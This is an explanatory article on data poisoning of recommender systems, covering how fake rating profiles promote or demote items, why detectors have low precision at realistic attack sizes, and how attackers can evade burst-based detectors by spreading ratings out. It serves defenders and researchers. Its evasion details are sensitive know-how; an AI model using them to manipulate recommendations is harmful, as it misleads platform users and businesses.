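# Defending recommender systems against data poisoning: detecting when an attack happens, finding the injected data, and cleaning up

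## How does false data get into a recommender, and what can the defender see?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person is likely to want from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services use them to suggest films, and news sites use them to decide which stories a reader sees first. The main technique is collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of many others and needs no description of the items.

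Anyone who can open an account can add to the data a recommender is trained on. Data poisoning means adding false records to that data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Older papers on recommenders call it a shilling attack or a profile injection attack. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, attribute the weakness mostly to the openness of these systems and their reliance on users' own judgements, and a service can hardly give up either. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, add that an operator cannot know in advance how much data will arrive or how it will be distributed, so there is no fixed template to compare a new account with. The motive is often commercial, as when a company pays people a small fee per rating to praise its own products or criticise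 a competitor's.

An attacker who poisons the training data changes the model itself, and so changes the recommendations that a great many users get, whereas altering one shopper's browsing history changes what that shopper sees for a session.

### Ratings, clicks and the model

The basic data structure is the rating matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. Each cell holds the rating that the user gave the item, if there is one. Here is a tiny invented example for films:

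| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 | 5 | | 4 | | 2 |
| User 2 | | 3 | | 4 | |
| User 3 | 4 | 2 | | | 3 |
| User 4 | 4 | 3 | | 4 | 5 |

User 4 is a fake account that exists to promote Film E. Nothing about the row gives that away.

Real rating matrices are mostly empty. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004), an early study of attacks, used a dataset of 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users, which fills about 4 per cent of the cells. The recommender predicts the missing ratings and shows each user the items with the highest predictions.

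A standard way of doing this is matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain at length. The method learns a short vector (a list of, say, 20 to 100 numbers) for each user and another for each item. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. One entry might come to track how serious or escapist a film is and, on the user's side, how much that person likes serious films, although nobody assigns these meanings. Training consists of finding the vectors that make the following quantity as small as possible:

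sum over all known ratings of (actual rating − user vector · item vector)² + λ × (squared lengths of the vectors)

The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The second part penalises large vectors, because the model would otherwise fit noise in the few known ratings. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most versions also learn a baseline for each user and item. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical user called Joe rates films 0.3 below average. The baseline for Joe and *Titanic* is therefore 3.9, and the vectors only have to account for how Joe's rating of *Titanic* differs from it.

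This formula weights every known rating equally, whoever entered it. A designer can give some ratings less weight, and Koren and colleagues mention adversarial users who try to tilt ratings as one reason to do so. However, someone then has to decide which ratings should get less weight.

Many services have few explicit ratings but many records of clicks, purchases and viewing times, which are called implicit feedback. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) points out that such data contain no clear dislikes, since a person who never watched a show may not have heard of it. The data are also noisy, because the television may be on while the viewer sleeps. A larger number indicates more confidence that the user likes the item, not that the user likes it more. The paper's model therefore treats any viewing as a "yes" and any absence as a weak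 "no", and weights each by 1 + 40 × the number of full viewings. The factor of 40 worked well in the paper's tests. A show an account has never watched gets weight 1, a show watched once gets 41, and one watched twice gets 81.

This makes repetition useful to an attacker. It also makes it harder to demote an item, because no click is equivalent to a one-star rating. The defender has less to examine, because an account that only clicks has no ratings to compare with other users' averages, only a set of items and click counts.

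Services work in a cycle: they collect ratings and clicks, train a model, serve recommendations from it, and collect the reactions for the next round of training. A false record therefore doesn't affect a trained model until the next training run, and then it affects every run that includes it. The cycle can also spread the damage to honest accounts. If a pushed item appears in more lists, more genuine users click on it, and their clicks also go into the training data. Lam and Riedl cite experiments in which users shifted their ratings towards the prediction the system showed them, even when it had been manipulated. However, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that the effect of injected data may fade as genuine data accumulate and the operator keeps updating the model. They say the long-run effect still needs to be studied.

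### What a fake profile consists of

A fake profile is the set of ratings or interactions from one account that the attacker controls. The attacker wants the system to recommend a target item more often (a push attack) or less often (a nuke attack). In a system with star ratings, the profile gives the target the highest rating for a push attack and the lowest for a nuke attack. It also rates other items, called filler items, to make the account resemble a real user's. It leaves the remaining items unrated, as real users do. The attack size is the number of fake profiles as a share of genuine users, so 50 fake profiles added to a system with 1,000 genuine users make an attack size of 5 per cent.

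The classic attack patterns differ in how they set the filler ratings. *Recommender Systems Robust to Data Poisoning using Trim Learning* (Hidano and Kiyomoto, 2020) defines them concisely.

- In a random attack, the filler ratings scatter around the average of all ratings in the system.
- In an average attack, each filler rating scatters around the average for that particular item, which the attacker has to know or estimate.
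- In a bandwagon attack, some of the fillers are the most popular items and get the top mark, while the rest scatter around the overall average.

Filler items provide cover, and they also determine which part of the audience the target item moves towards. Matrix factorisation commonly trains on one rating at a time. If an account gives an item five stars where the model predicted three, the training step moves the item's vector in the direction of the account's vector, by an amount proportional to the error. The account's vector comes from everything else the account has rated, which for a fake account includes the fillers.

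A defender who has worked out a fixed pattern can look for it, so more recent attacks mostly don't use one. Wang and colleagues describe these attacks as one optimisation problem nested inside another. The attacker looks for the set of fake profiles that best serves the goal after a model has trained on the real and fake data together. Attackers seldom have access to the real model, so they often use a substitute. How realistic this is depends on what the attacker can see. *Spattack* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to all or much of the interaction history, when real platforms' data are often sparse, distributed or private. That is a fair objection to the published success rates, but a defence shouldn't rely on attackers needing that much data. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes an attack designed for partial data,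 and its fake profiles contain written reviews as well as numbers.

### Why watching the average is not enough

Suppose an item has 50 genuine ratings with a mean of 3.2, and 20 fake accounts each give it five stars. The sum of the ratings rises from 160 to 260 and the number of ratings from 50 to 70, so the mean rises to about 3.7. An operator who charts item averages would have a reasonable chance of noticing a jump of half a star.

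But a personalised model predicts ratings for each user separately, so fake ratings can change its recommendations without changing an item's average. Suppose that half of the 50 genuine raters are thriller fans and half dislike thrillers, and that both groups rate the item 3.2 on average. This time, 11 of the 20 fake accounts have the history of a thriller fan and give the item five stars, while the other nine have the history of someone who avoids thrillers and give it one star. The fake ratings sum to 64, or 20 × 3.2, so the mean stays at 3.2 and the chart doesn't change. Yet the average among apparent thriller fans is now 3.75, and among the others it is about 2.6. A model that has learnt to tell the two groups apart will predict higher ratings for thriller fans, the people most likely to buy the item, and move it up their recommendation lists.

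The numbers are artificial, and the effect would be less clear-cut in a real model with many dimensions and a penalty on large vectors. But because the model represents the target item with a vector rather than a single number, an attacker can move that vector a long way without changing the item's average rating.

### What the defender has to work with

An operator has timestamped ratings and clicks, as well as account data such as the sign-up date, device, network address and perhaps payment history. It also has the model's outputs, which it can compare from month to month if it keeps old versions of the model. Academic researchers mostly work with public data sets that contain the ratings and little else, so published detectors may leave much of a platform's evidence unused.

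The operator does not know which of this evidence matters. Accounts are not labelled as fake or genuine. Many detectors need such labels for training, but Hidano and Kiyomoto note that they are hard to get in practice. The operator also does not know whether there is an attack, when it began, what its target is or how many fake accounts it uses. Any one of these facts would make the others easier to find. An operator who knew the target could check the accounts that rated it, and one who knew the start date could fall back on a model from before it. Without any of these facts, the operator has to search all accounts, items and dates, while genuine tastes shift (concept drift) and the fake profiles may closely copy genuine ones.

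The quality figures that operators already track may barely change during a successful attack. Lam and Riedl used the film data described above and a recommender that predicts a person's rating from those of the 20 most similar users. They added 100 fake accounts to the 7,463 genuine ones, in an average attack that pushed 22 target films. The average number of target films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about eleven, which they describe as a nineteen-fold increase. The usual measure of accuracy at the time was the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. It rose by only 0.019 on a five-point scale, and by no more than 0.023 in any of their 24 experiments.

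A simple count of ratings per account would have exposed the attack. Each of the hundred fake accounts rated every film in the catalogue, while the average genuine user had rated about 134, so the fake accounts added some 340,000 ratings to a data set of a million. The accuracy figure barely moved because it averages over all films, and the harm was limited to 22 of them. Averaging can hide harm in current systems in the same way, but the size of the effect does not carry over, because the result is more than twenty years old and concerns an older type of recommender. In the same study, a variant that compares items instead of users was much harder to manipulate.

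### Measures, and a running example

Researchers usually measure the damage done by a push attack by the hit rate, the share of users whose recommendation list contains the target item. The hit rate depends on the length of the list, so papers include the length in the name, as in "hit rate at 10" for a top-ten list. If 200 out of 100,000 users had the item in their top ten before the attack and 2,000 have it afterwards, the hit rate at 10 has risen from 0.2 to 2 per cent. When there are several target items, researchers average their hit rates.

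Detectors need other measures. Recall is the share of fake profiles that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged profiles that are in fact fake. The false positive rate is the share of genuine users that the detector flags. (Papers on recommenders also use "precision" and "recall" for the quality of the recommendations, which is a separate matter.)

Suppose a service has 100,000 genuine accounts and 500 fake ones, an attack size of 0.5 per cent. Its detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Later sections use the same service as an example.

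| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake accounts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Genuine accounts | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 1,450 accounts, of which 450 are fake, so its precision is 31 per cent. More than two thirds of the people whom the service would accuse, or whose ratings it would discard, have done nothing wrong. To reach a precision of 90 per cent at the same recall, the detector could raise only 50 false alarms among 100,000 genuine accounts, a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent. Precision is low because there are 200 genuine accounts for every fake one. In an experiment with an attack size of 10 or 20 per cent, which is within the range that Hidano and Kiyomoto used, the same detector would have far higher precision than it does here.

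One column of the table would not be available to an operator. Calculating recall requires the true number of fake accounts, which nobody knows on a live service. Researchers get round this by taking a public data set, treating everyone in it as genuine, and adding fake profiles they have made themselves. The operator of the service above would see 1,450 flagged accounts and could investigate a sample of them to estimate precision. The 50 fake accounts the detector missed would look like the other 99,000.

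## Are effective defences really scarce?

There are many published defences against data poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues review 43 countermeasures against 31 attacks, and the 2024 survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues covers 46 papers on defence and 48 on attack. It is much harder to find evidence that a defence works outside the setting its designers chose, and researchers disagree on this point.

### What the surveys count

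Nguyen and colleagues list 35 methods that detect fake profiles and eight that make the recommender harder to mislead without detecting anything. Of the 35 detectors, 11 are supervised (they learn from labelled examples of fake and genuine accounts), two are semi-supervised (they combine a few labels with many unlabelled accounts), and 22 are unsupervised (they use no labels).

Wang, Yu and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Filtering removes suspicious data before training. A filter may be a classifier trained on labelled examples, a clustering method that discards groups of accounts unlike the rest, or a model that estimates the probability that each record is malicious. Robust training acts while the model learns. Methods include training against a simulated attacker, giving doubtful records less weight, and adding information such as text or social links.

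Both totals make effective defences seem more plentiful than they are. Going by the dates in Nguyen and colleagues' list, 25 of the 43 countermeasures appeared in 2016 or earlier, before most of the attacks that use machine learning to compose fake profiles. Only nine date from 2020 or later. Wang, Yu and colleagues' total includes methods built for other purposes. One discards clicks that produce large training errors, because accidental clicks tend to produce them. Others correct for the fact that people choose which items to rate. Such methods might also weaken an attack, but accidental clicks, unlike an attacker's, don't all favour the same item, so handling them well is only weak evidence that a method would work against an attack.

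Nguyen and colleagues also map which countermeasures should work against which attacks. They find only a few countermeasures that are weak against specific attacks, yet they warn that recommenders have vulnerabilities for which no effective countermeasure exists. They made the map by matching the traits of an attack with the traits a countermeasure looks for, and ran no quantitative comparison. A pairing with no weakness on the map may therefore never have been tested, which makes the two statements easier to reconcile.

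### Pessimists and optimists

Baker and colleagues write that earlier defences succeed in other machine learning tasks but that "little is effective" for collaborative filtering. They have a reason to judge earlier defences harshly, because they are proposing their own, poison-tolerant collaborative filtering, which they describe as highly robust.

Entezari and Papalexakis, in *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*, likewise say that very little work exists on making recommenders robust, but they report good results. They used data on 13,100 users and 14,000 places from Gowalla, a social network on which people shared their locations, and added 131 fake accounts generated by an attack method from 2020. They compressed each account's history to 20 numbers and trained a classifier to separate fake accounts from genuine ones. It found about 85 per cent of the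 fakes. The attack raised the target items' hit rate at 50 from 10.2 to 14.2 per cent, and removing the flagged accounts and retraining lowered it to 11.0 per cent. The defence reversed about four fifths of the increase without making the recommendations as a whole any worse.

This is a success at a fairly realistic attack size of 1 per cent. But the classifier had learnt from examples of the attack it then had to detect, and Entezari and Papalexakis say that each new kind of attack would require new examples. They also chose the classifier for its recall, reasoning that flagging a genuine user does not harm the recommendations.

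In Data Skeptic's interview *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Aditya Chichani, a machine learning engineer at Walmart, says many companies would rather leave a few attackers in the system than remove genuine users and lose their trust. He studied these attacks as a student and does not work on them at Walmart, so this is informed opinion and not a description of Walmart's systems. A company with that preference would set a stricter threshold for flagging users and catch fewer fakes than the researchers did with the same classifier.

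### Nobody publishes a labelled attack

The best test of a detector would be a log from a real platform in which investigators had marked every fake account. Chichani doubts that any company would release one, because revealing how many fakes it found and how it found them would help the next attacker. He says this is why most papers on the subject come from universities.

Researchers therefore make their own attacks. Chichani's student project injected fake profiles into MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings by about 1,000 volunteers. Researchers still do this with newer attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) evaluates its attack on the larger MovieLens-1M, though it also tests the attack against three existing defence models. *AlignPoison* (2026), an attack on recommenders that generate suggestions much as a language model generates text, also relies on simulation and public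 data, and leaves a systematic study of defences outside its scope.

When one team writes both the fake profiles and the detector, the detector may just learn patterns specific to the program that generated the profiles. Chichani's project provides weak evidence of this. His detector easily found random and average attacks, in which the fake accounts rate many items in nearly the same way, but it was less reliable against attacks that used more knowledge of the system.

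Commercial data sets probably already contain some fake users. A researcher who treats every user in the original data as genuine will count each fake the detector finds there as a false alarm, which could lower a good detector's score.

### The arithmetic of rare fakes

In the running example, a detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent had a precision of only 31 per cent. Nothing about the detector has to change for that figure to look much better or much worse:

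| Attack size | Fake accounts | Fakes flagged | Genuine users flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

In general,

precision = (recall × attack size) / (recall × attack size + false positive rate)

More than half of the flagged accounts are fake only if the false positive rate is below recall × attack size. If an attack adds 100 fake accounts per 100,000 genuine users (an attack size of 0.1 per cent) and the detector catches 90 of them, it must flag fewer than 90 of those genuine users.

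Some laboratory tests, including Hidano and Kiyomoto's, use attacks as large as the one in the top row. Wang, Yu and colleagues note that researchers often limit the attacker to 1 per cent of users, as in the second row, and they consider even that expensive for a real attacker. The bottom rows are more plausible for a large service.

Some common measures hide the problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues list AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, among the usual scores for detectors. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake account gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so it does not depend on the number of fakes. The detector in the example would have an AUC of about 0.945 in every row of the table, which looks excellent even where eleven out of twelve flagged users are genuine.

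Tests on small data sets cannot settle the matter either. MovieLens 100K has 943 users, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Even if a detector raises no false alarms, its true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. At that rate, it would wrongly flag some 320 people on the example service, and its precision would be 58 per cent.

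Designers of supervised detectors know about class imbalance: genuine accounts greatly outnumber fake ones, so a classifier can score well by labelling every account genuine. Nguyen and colleagues describe SVM-TIA, a 2016 detector that counters this by generating extra artificial examples of fake accounts. These examples help the classifier learn what fakes look like, but they do not add fakes to the platform, so the detector's precision in use still follows the formula above.

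A second check helps more. Chichani describes a tiered approach in which a simple rule picks out suspicious accounts, more advanced models examine them, and a person may make the final decision. Suppose the example service runs a second check on its 1,450 flagged accounts, and this check still flags 90 per cent of the fakes but clears 95 per cent of the genuine users. That leaves 405 fakes and 50 genuine users flagged, so precision is 89 per cent, while recall falls to 81 per cent. The calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, which is more likely if the second check uses different evidence, such as devices or payment records.

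### Why borrowed defences fit badly

Much research on poisoning concerns image classifiers, and its defences rely on information that ratings lack. Each training picture has a label, such as "cat", so a defender can look for pictures that don't resemble others with the same label. A rating has no correct answer, so if someone gives five stars to a film that most people dislike, the rating may be fake or the person may like the film.

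Images are also dense, since every pixel has a value and any two images of equal size can be compared point by point. Two users of a recommender system, however, may have no items in common. The Yelp data in one benchmark have 54,632 users, 34,474 items and about 24 interactions per user. If people chose items at random, only about one pair of users in 60 would share one. Popular items make overlaps more common, but a method that looks for outliers still has little data to compare, and real users with unusual tastes look like outliers anyway.

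Entezari and Papalexakis tried to adapt one such defence to recommender systems. In work on images and graphs, they and others had found that attackers who want to stay unnoticed mostly alter the fine detail, so a simplified copy of the data loses much of the attack. For ratings, they made this copy by rebuilding the matrix from only its strongest underlying patterns, which requires no labelled fakes. The number of patterns kept is the rank, so the result is called a low-rank copy.

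It worked poorly on the Gowalla data when applied to the whole matrix. A rank of 3,500 cut the target hit rate from 14.2 to 10.3 per cent, almost to its level before the attack. But it also cut the share of users whose list contained at least one of their own held-back places from 75.8 to 70.9 per cent. A rank of 5,000 avoided that loss but left about half of the attack's effect in place. The sparse matrix has too many weak but genuine patterns for a simple copy to keep them all.

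Cutting the matrix into small patches and simplifying each separately did better. With patches of size 300 and a rank of 80, the target hit rate was 10.9 per cent and the overall figure 75.1 per cent. Why this worked is less clear, because patches of size 100 with a rank of 90, which should hardly simplify anything, also removed about 70 per cent of the attack's effect.

The headline result comes from a harder test on MovieLens 100K, with 250 fake accounts from two different attacks. The attacks raised the target items' hit rate at 10 from 14.3 to 23.5 per cent, and the defence lowered it to 15.7 per cent. However, when Entezari and Papalexakis applied the same defence to data without any fakes, the target items' hit rate rose from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent. The defence itself can evidently shift the figure by more than the 1.4-point gap that remained after it was used against the attacks. It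 also reduced the overall hit rate on the clean data from 82.9 to 80.1 per cent, so the operator would lose some accuracy even when nobody was attacking.

### What a shared benchmark shows

A common benchmark would at least let researchers compare defences under the same conditions. An early library, SDLib, contained both attacks and detectors. In *RecAD*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) criticise it for including outdated attacks and for not covering the whole process, from generating an attack through detection to the effect on the recommender. Their own library, RecAD, generates fake profiles, lets a defence filter the data, trains a recommender on what remains and measures the result. It also controls which data the attacker can see. Wang, Yu and colleagues judge that SDLib, RecAD and a third library, ARLib, all leave many recommendation scenarios uncovered.

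RecAD's comparison of eight attacks is instructive for defenders too. These are some of its results for the target items' hit rate at 50:

| | MovieLens-1M | Yelp | Amazon games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 3.0% | 3.8% | 0.03% |
| Random attack | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average attack | 1.7% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| AIA | 4.6% | 4.7% | 42.8% |
| AUSH | 4.3% | 3.9% | 43.9% |

AIA and AUSH are attacks that learn what the fake profiles should contain, in this experiment with access to 20 per cent of the data. On films and on Yelp, the random and average attacks lowered the hit rate of the items they were meant to promote, so a detector that removed their fake profiles would have high recall but prevent no harm. The average attack was highly effective in Lam and Riedl's 2004 experiment, but that was against another kind of recommender and with fake accounts that rated every film.

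The differences between data sets are just as large. AUSH had little effect on Yelp, but on the Amazon data it got its target items recommended to more than 40% of users. The Amazon set has only about seven interactions per item, compared with about 150 in the MovieLens film data, so a few fake accounts probably have much more influence there. Even if a defence works against AUSH on MovieLens, a small shop might face a far stronger attack.

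Wang, Ye and colleagues then ran six detectors against five attacks. Their results for DegreeSAD, a supervised detector, show how much precision depends on the share of fake accounts in the test data. Against AIA, its recall was 63 per cent and its precision 72 per cent. It correctly passed 84.5 per cent of genuine users, so it wrongly flagged 15.5 per cent. These rates are consistent with each other only if the test data contained about 64 fake accounts for every 100 genuine ones. On the example service, with 500 fakes among 100,000 genuine users, the same detection rates would flag 315 fakes and 15,500 genuine users, reducing precision to 2 per cent.

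DegreeSAD also scored almost the same on all five attacks, with recall between 62.7 and 63.2 per cent, whether the fake profiles were random or carefully optimised. The two kinds are unlikely to be equally hard to detect, so the detector may be responding to something all the fake profiles shared, or the test may not have distinguished well between the attacks. Either way, the result is poor evidence that DegreeSAD can detect a new attack.

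### What a fair test requires

All these tests use attacks that predate the defence or were designed without considering it. An adaptive attacker designs the fake profiles with the defence in mind. In their survey, Wang, Yu and colleagues list two such attacks, RecUP and GSA-GANs, whose designers checked their profiles against current detectors. The survey also warns that researchers who develop attacks and defences separately tend to underestimate the adversary.

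To test a defence fairly, its designers should fix it completely, including the threshold, and then give a copy to people who try to break it. Those people solve the attacker's problem with the defence built in:

choose the fake profiles that maximise the target's hit rate in a model trained on filter(real data + fake profiles)

The filter stands for whatever the defence removes or down-weights. An attack on a defended model is harder to optimise than one on an undefended model, because a filter that only keeps or drops accounts doesn't show how close a profile came to passing. If one optimisation method fails, the defence may be strong or the method may be unsuitable, so testers should try several, including crude ones such as copying genuine users' histories. They should also report how much the attacker knew and how many accounts the attack used. Operators shouldn't count on the defence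 staying secret.

A defence can be tested only against an attack that works when there is no defence. The test should include attack sizes well below 1 per cent, more than one data set and different kinds of target. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*'s tests on one recommender, an older attack raised the hit rate at 20 of popular items from 8.7 to 11.1 per cent and that of unpopular items from 0.26 to 0.49 per cent. Popular items gained more in percentage points, but unpopular items gained much more relative to their starting rate. A researcher can therefore make the same attack look serious or trivial by choosing the target and measure.

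The defence also has to be tested on data without an attack, since operators face no attack most of the time. This test measures how many genuine users the defence flags and how much it reduces recommendation quality. When the data does contain an attack, measuring overall quality is not enough, because a push attack can succeed while average quality barely changes. Wang, Yu and colleagues nevertheless list only measures of overall quality for robust training.

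The most useful result is the highest hit rate that the attacker can reach with the defence in place. Recall is a poor substitute because a detector that finds 90 per cent of today's fake profiles may still miss the 50 that do the damage. A detector with much lower recall may be more useful if the only fake profiles it misses are too ordinary to promote anything.

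## Why is it hard to tell when an attack is under way?

The detector on the example service ran once, over all 100,500 accounts. On a live service, someone also has to decide when to run it. *Temporal Defences for Robust Recommendations* (Lathia, Hailes and Capra, 2010) points out that such detectors take a lot of computation. Administrators do not know when they are under attack, so they do not know when a run would be worthwhile. The paper also notes that these detectors usually assume the fake profiles are already complete, but fake accounts can affect recommendations while they are still adding ratings.

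### Four dates

Suppose a service retrains its model once a week and an attack begins on day 1.

| Date | Example | What the operator could examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First injection | Day 1 | Incoming ratings, clicks and account data |
| First training run that includes the fake data | Day 7 | A new model that no user has seen yet |
| First visible change in recommendations | Day 14 | The lists that users received |
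| Discovery | Day 60 | Whatever an investigation turns up |

The harm begins on day 8, when the new model goes live. Any item's hit rate fluctuates, so in this example the operator needs a week of data to clearly distinguish the target's rise from normal variation. If the attack raises the hit rate at 10 from 0.2 to 2 per cent, an extra 1,800 of the 100,000 users have the item in their top ten during that week. An alarm on live recommendations can't prevent this, because it goes off only after the recommendations have changed.

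The detection delay is the time between the first injected record and the alarm. If the first record is injected on day 1 and the alarm is raised on day 14, the delay is 13 days. Discovery of the attack can come much later, because an alarm only indicates that something has changed, and someone still has to find out why.

An operator can gain some time by comparing the new model's lists with the old model's on day 7, before release, which would catch a large jump. But every retraining moves many items up and down for legitimate reasons, and a gradual attack may move its target only slightly each week. If a service updates its model continuously, the first two dates almost coincide, leaving hardly any time for this check.

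Attacks on a large marketplace may not have a single start date to look for. Nguyen and colleagues write that marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay suffer these attacks daily. If so, attacks overlap, and the operator has no reference period that is certain to be clean.

### Looking for a burst in one item's ratings

The operator has to monitor incoming data to raise an alarm before the fake data reach the model. Many time-based detectors monitor each item separately, because a push attack on a rating system has to include ratings of its target item, whatever else its accounts do.

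*Attack detection in time series for recommender systems* (Zhang, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2006) orders an item's ratings by time and divides them into windows of k consecutive ratings. It then calculates each window's average rating and its entropy, a measure of how evenly the ratings spread over the possible scores. A run of fake five-star ratings raises the average and lowers the entropy.

They also derive the best window size for a known number of fake profiles. A simplified calculation shows why that number matters. Suppose an item's genuine ratings average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and 50 fake five-star ratings arrive in a row.

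| Window size | Average of a window with as many fakes as fit | Usual fluctuation of a window's average | Rise in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 ratings | 5.00 | 0.49 | 3.0 |
| 50 ratings | 5.00 | 0.16 | 9.6 |
| 500 ratings | 3.65 | 0.05 | 3.0 |

The small window is noisy, and the large one dilutes the fakes with 450 genuine ratings. The best window is as large as the attack. If there were only five fakes, the window of 50 would show a rise of less than one standard deviation. The operator therefore needs to know the size of the attack to choose the window that would reveal it. For practical use, Zhang and colleagues propose a heuristic that changes the window size as it runs.

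A window boundary can also split an attack. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals*, tested Zhang and colleagues' method on nuke attacks. The version that uses averages found 98 per cent of the fakes when there were ten of them but only 59 per cent when there were 50. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to fixed windows splitting the larger attacks. However, they were promoting a rival method, and they treated the window as fixed although Zhang and colleagues also offer an adaptive one.

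Their own method lets the gaps between ratings determine the windows:

1. List the time gaps between an item's successive ratings and cut the history at the longest gap.
2. Cut each piece again in the same way until its longest and shortest gaps differ by less than about 23 minutes, or until it has no more than ten gaps.
3. Compare every pair of windows with a modified t-test. An ordinary t-test relates the difference between two averages to the variation within the two groups.
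4. Keep the windows that differ from unusually many others, provided that they also have shorter gaps and more ratings than average.
5. When looking for a push attack, discard the ratings below the window's average and flag the rest.

In step 3, Yuan and colleagues divide the sum of the ratings in a window by the number of different rating values instead of the number of ratings, so 50 five-star ratings have an "average" of 250. This makes windows with many ratings stand out, but the paper's 95 per cent limits no longer have their usual meaning.

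They tested the method on MovieLens 100K, with 10 to 50 fake profiles aimed at each of 50 randomly chosen films. For push attacks, recall was 96.5 per cent with ten fakes and about 99 per cent with 20 or more. For nuke attacks, it was 90.5 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with 50. The false positive rate stayed below 2.8 per cent. On the example service, which has 500 fakes, a rate just under that would wrongly flag nearly 2,800 people.

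In these tests, successive fake ratings were no more than 1,000 seconds apart, so even an attack with 50 fakes lasted less than 14 hours. Yuan and colleagues also used simulated attacks to choose the 23-minute threshold. For three of the four types of film in their data, the best range of thresholds began at 1,000 seconds (0.278 hours). The threshold therefore seems to reflect the spacing of fake ratings in their simulated attacks, and a real attacker may space them differently.

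*A novel Kalman Filter based shilling attack detection algorithm* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) uses prediction errors to detect attacks. A Kalman filter predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual value, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error. Here, it predicts the running sum of an item's ratings, assuming that new ratings will have the same average as the old ones. Suppose an item has 100 ratings that sum to 350, and the next block contains 20 ratings that sum to 90. The filter predicts a new total of 350 × 120/100 = 420, but the actual total is 440, so the error is 20, or 1.0 per new rating.

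The method raises an alarm only if the error per rating and the total error both exceed thresholds learnt from other data. A few enthusiastic ratings can produce a large error per rating but not a large total, while many ordinary ratings can produce a large total but not a large error per rating. Liu and colleagues divided 215 days of MovieLens 100K into four-day blocks and attacked five films. Precision stayed above 80 per cent, but both precision and recall were lower for small bandwagon attacks. They also added a check on the share of ratings that are either the highest or the lowest possible, to cover the case where one attacker promotes an item while another demotes it, leaving its average almost unchanged.

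Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Shilling attack detection for recommender systems based on credibility of group users*, combine timing with the credibility of accounts. They estimate how far each account's ratings deviate from what the recommender predicts, and treat a large deviation as a sign of low credibility. They then divide the ratings into time windows and look for windows where features such as the number of ratings, the average rating and the credibility of the group are abnormal. A second stage searches the suspicious windows for a common target and clears accounts that don't fit.

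In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the first stage placed 91 per cent of the fakes in a suspicious window when the attack size was 2 per cent, and 97 per cent when it was 20 per cent. The second stage cannot recover a fake that the first has missed. When fake profiles rated 3 per cent of the items as filler, final recall was 91 per cent at an attack size of 20 per cent, 86.5 per cent at 10 per cent and 69 per cent at 2 per cent. Even the smallest of these attacks is four times the size of the one on the example service. The tests used several film data sets, including a subset of Netflix ratings, and recall was higher on the larger ones, where the same percentage means more fake accounts.

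All four methods assume that the fake ratings arrive in a burst. Yuan and colleagues state this most explicitly, saying that attackers inject many profiles in a short time to save costs and that the attack takes up only a tiny part of the item's history. This reasonably describes a careless attacker, but the attacks used in the tests were designed to behave this way, so high recall on them is no evidence that real attackers do.

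### Why an attacker might slow down

Lathia and colleagues argue that a simple defence gives attackers a reason to spread their ratings out over time. They took samples of 10,000 Netflix users, simulated weekly updates, and had 100 fake accounts each rate about 10,000 films at random in one week. Ignoring each new account's ratings until the account returned in a later week eliminated the effect of the attack. It also made predictions slightly better in some weeks before the attack. An attacker can get round this rule only by using the same accounts in more than one week.

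Slowing an attack down can weaken it. When the same number of fake ratings arrived over 10, 20, 50 or 100 weeks, the longer attacks did less damage to overall accuracy, probably because more genuine ratings came in meanwhile. But these attacks were random and had no target item. An attacker who wants to promote one item may lose less by waiting. Suppose the item gets 20 genuine ratings a day, and the attacker adds 30 fake ones, either all on the first day or one a day. After 30 days, the item has 600 genuine and 30 fake ratings in both cases. A model that ignores dates would learn much the same thing from either set, so the slower attacker has only had to wait for the full effect.

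To catch attacks in progress, Lathia and colleagues monitored the average number of ratings per active user, the number and activity of unusually heavy raters, and the ratings of individual items. The first two monitors found large groups of very active fake accounts but could miss attacks that supplied up to about 12 per cent of a week's ratings. The item monitor was meant to find the remaining attacks, in which many accounts rate only a few items each. When many accounts rated the target item in the same week, this monitor's recall was close to 99 per cent and its precision close to 70 per cent.

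This monitor raises an alarm only if the week's average for an item differs from its historical average by nearly two stars. If the genuine average is 3.5 and there is one fake five-star rating for every 20 genuine ratings, the average rises by 0.07 stars, however long the window is. Lathia and colleagues also assumed that fake accounts work at a constant rate, and left to future work the case where attackers change their rate gradually.

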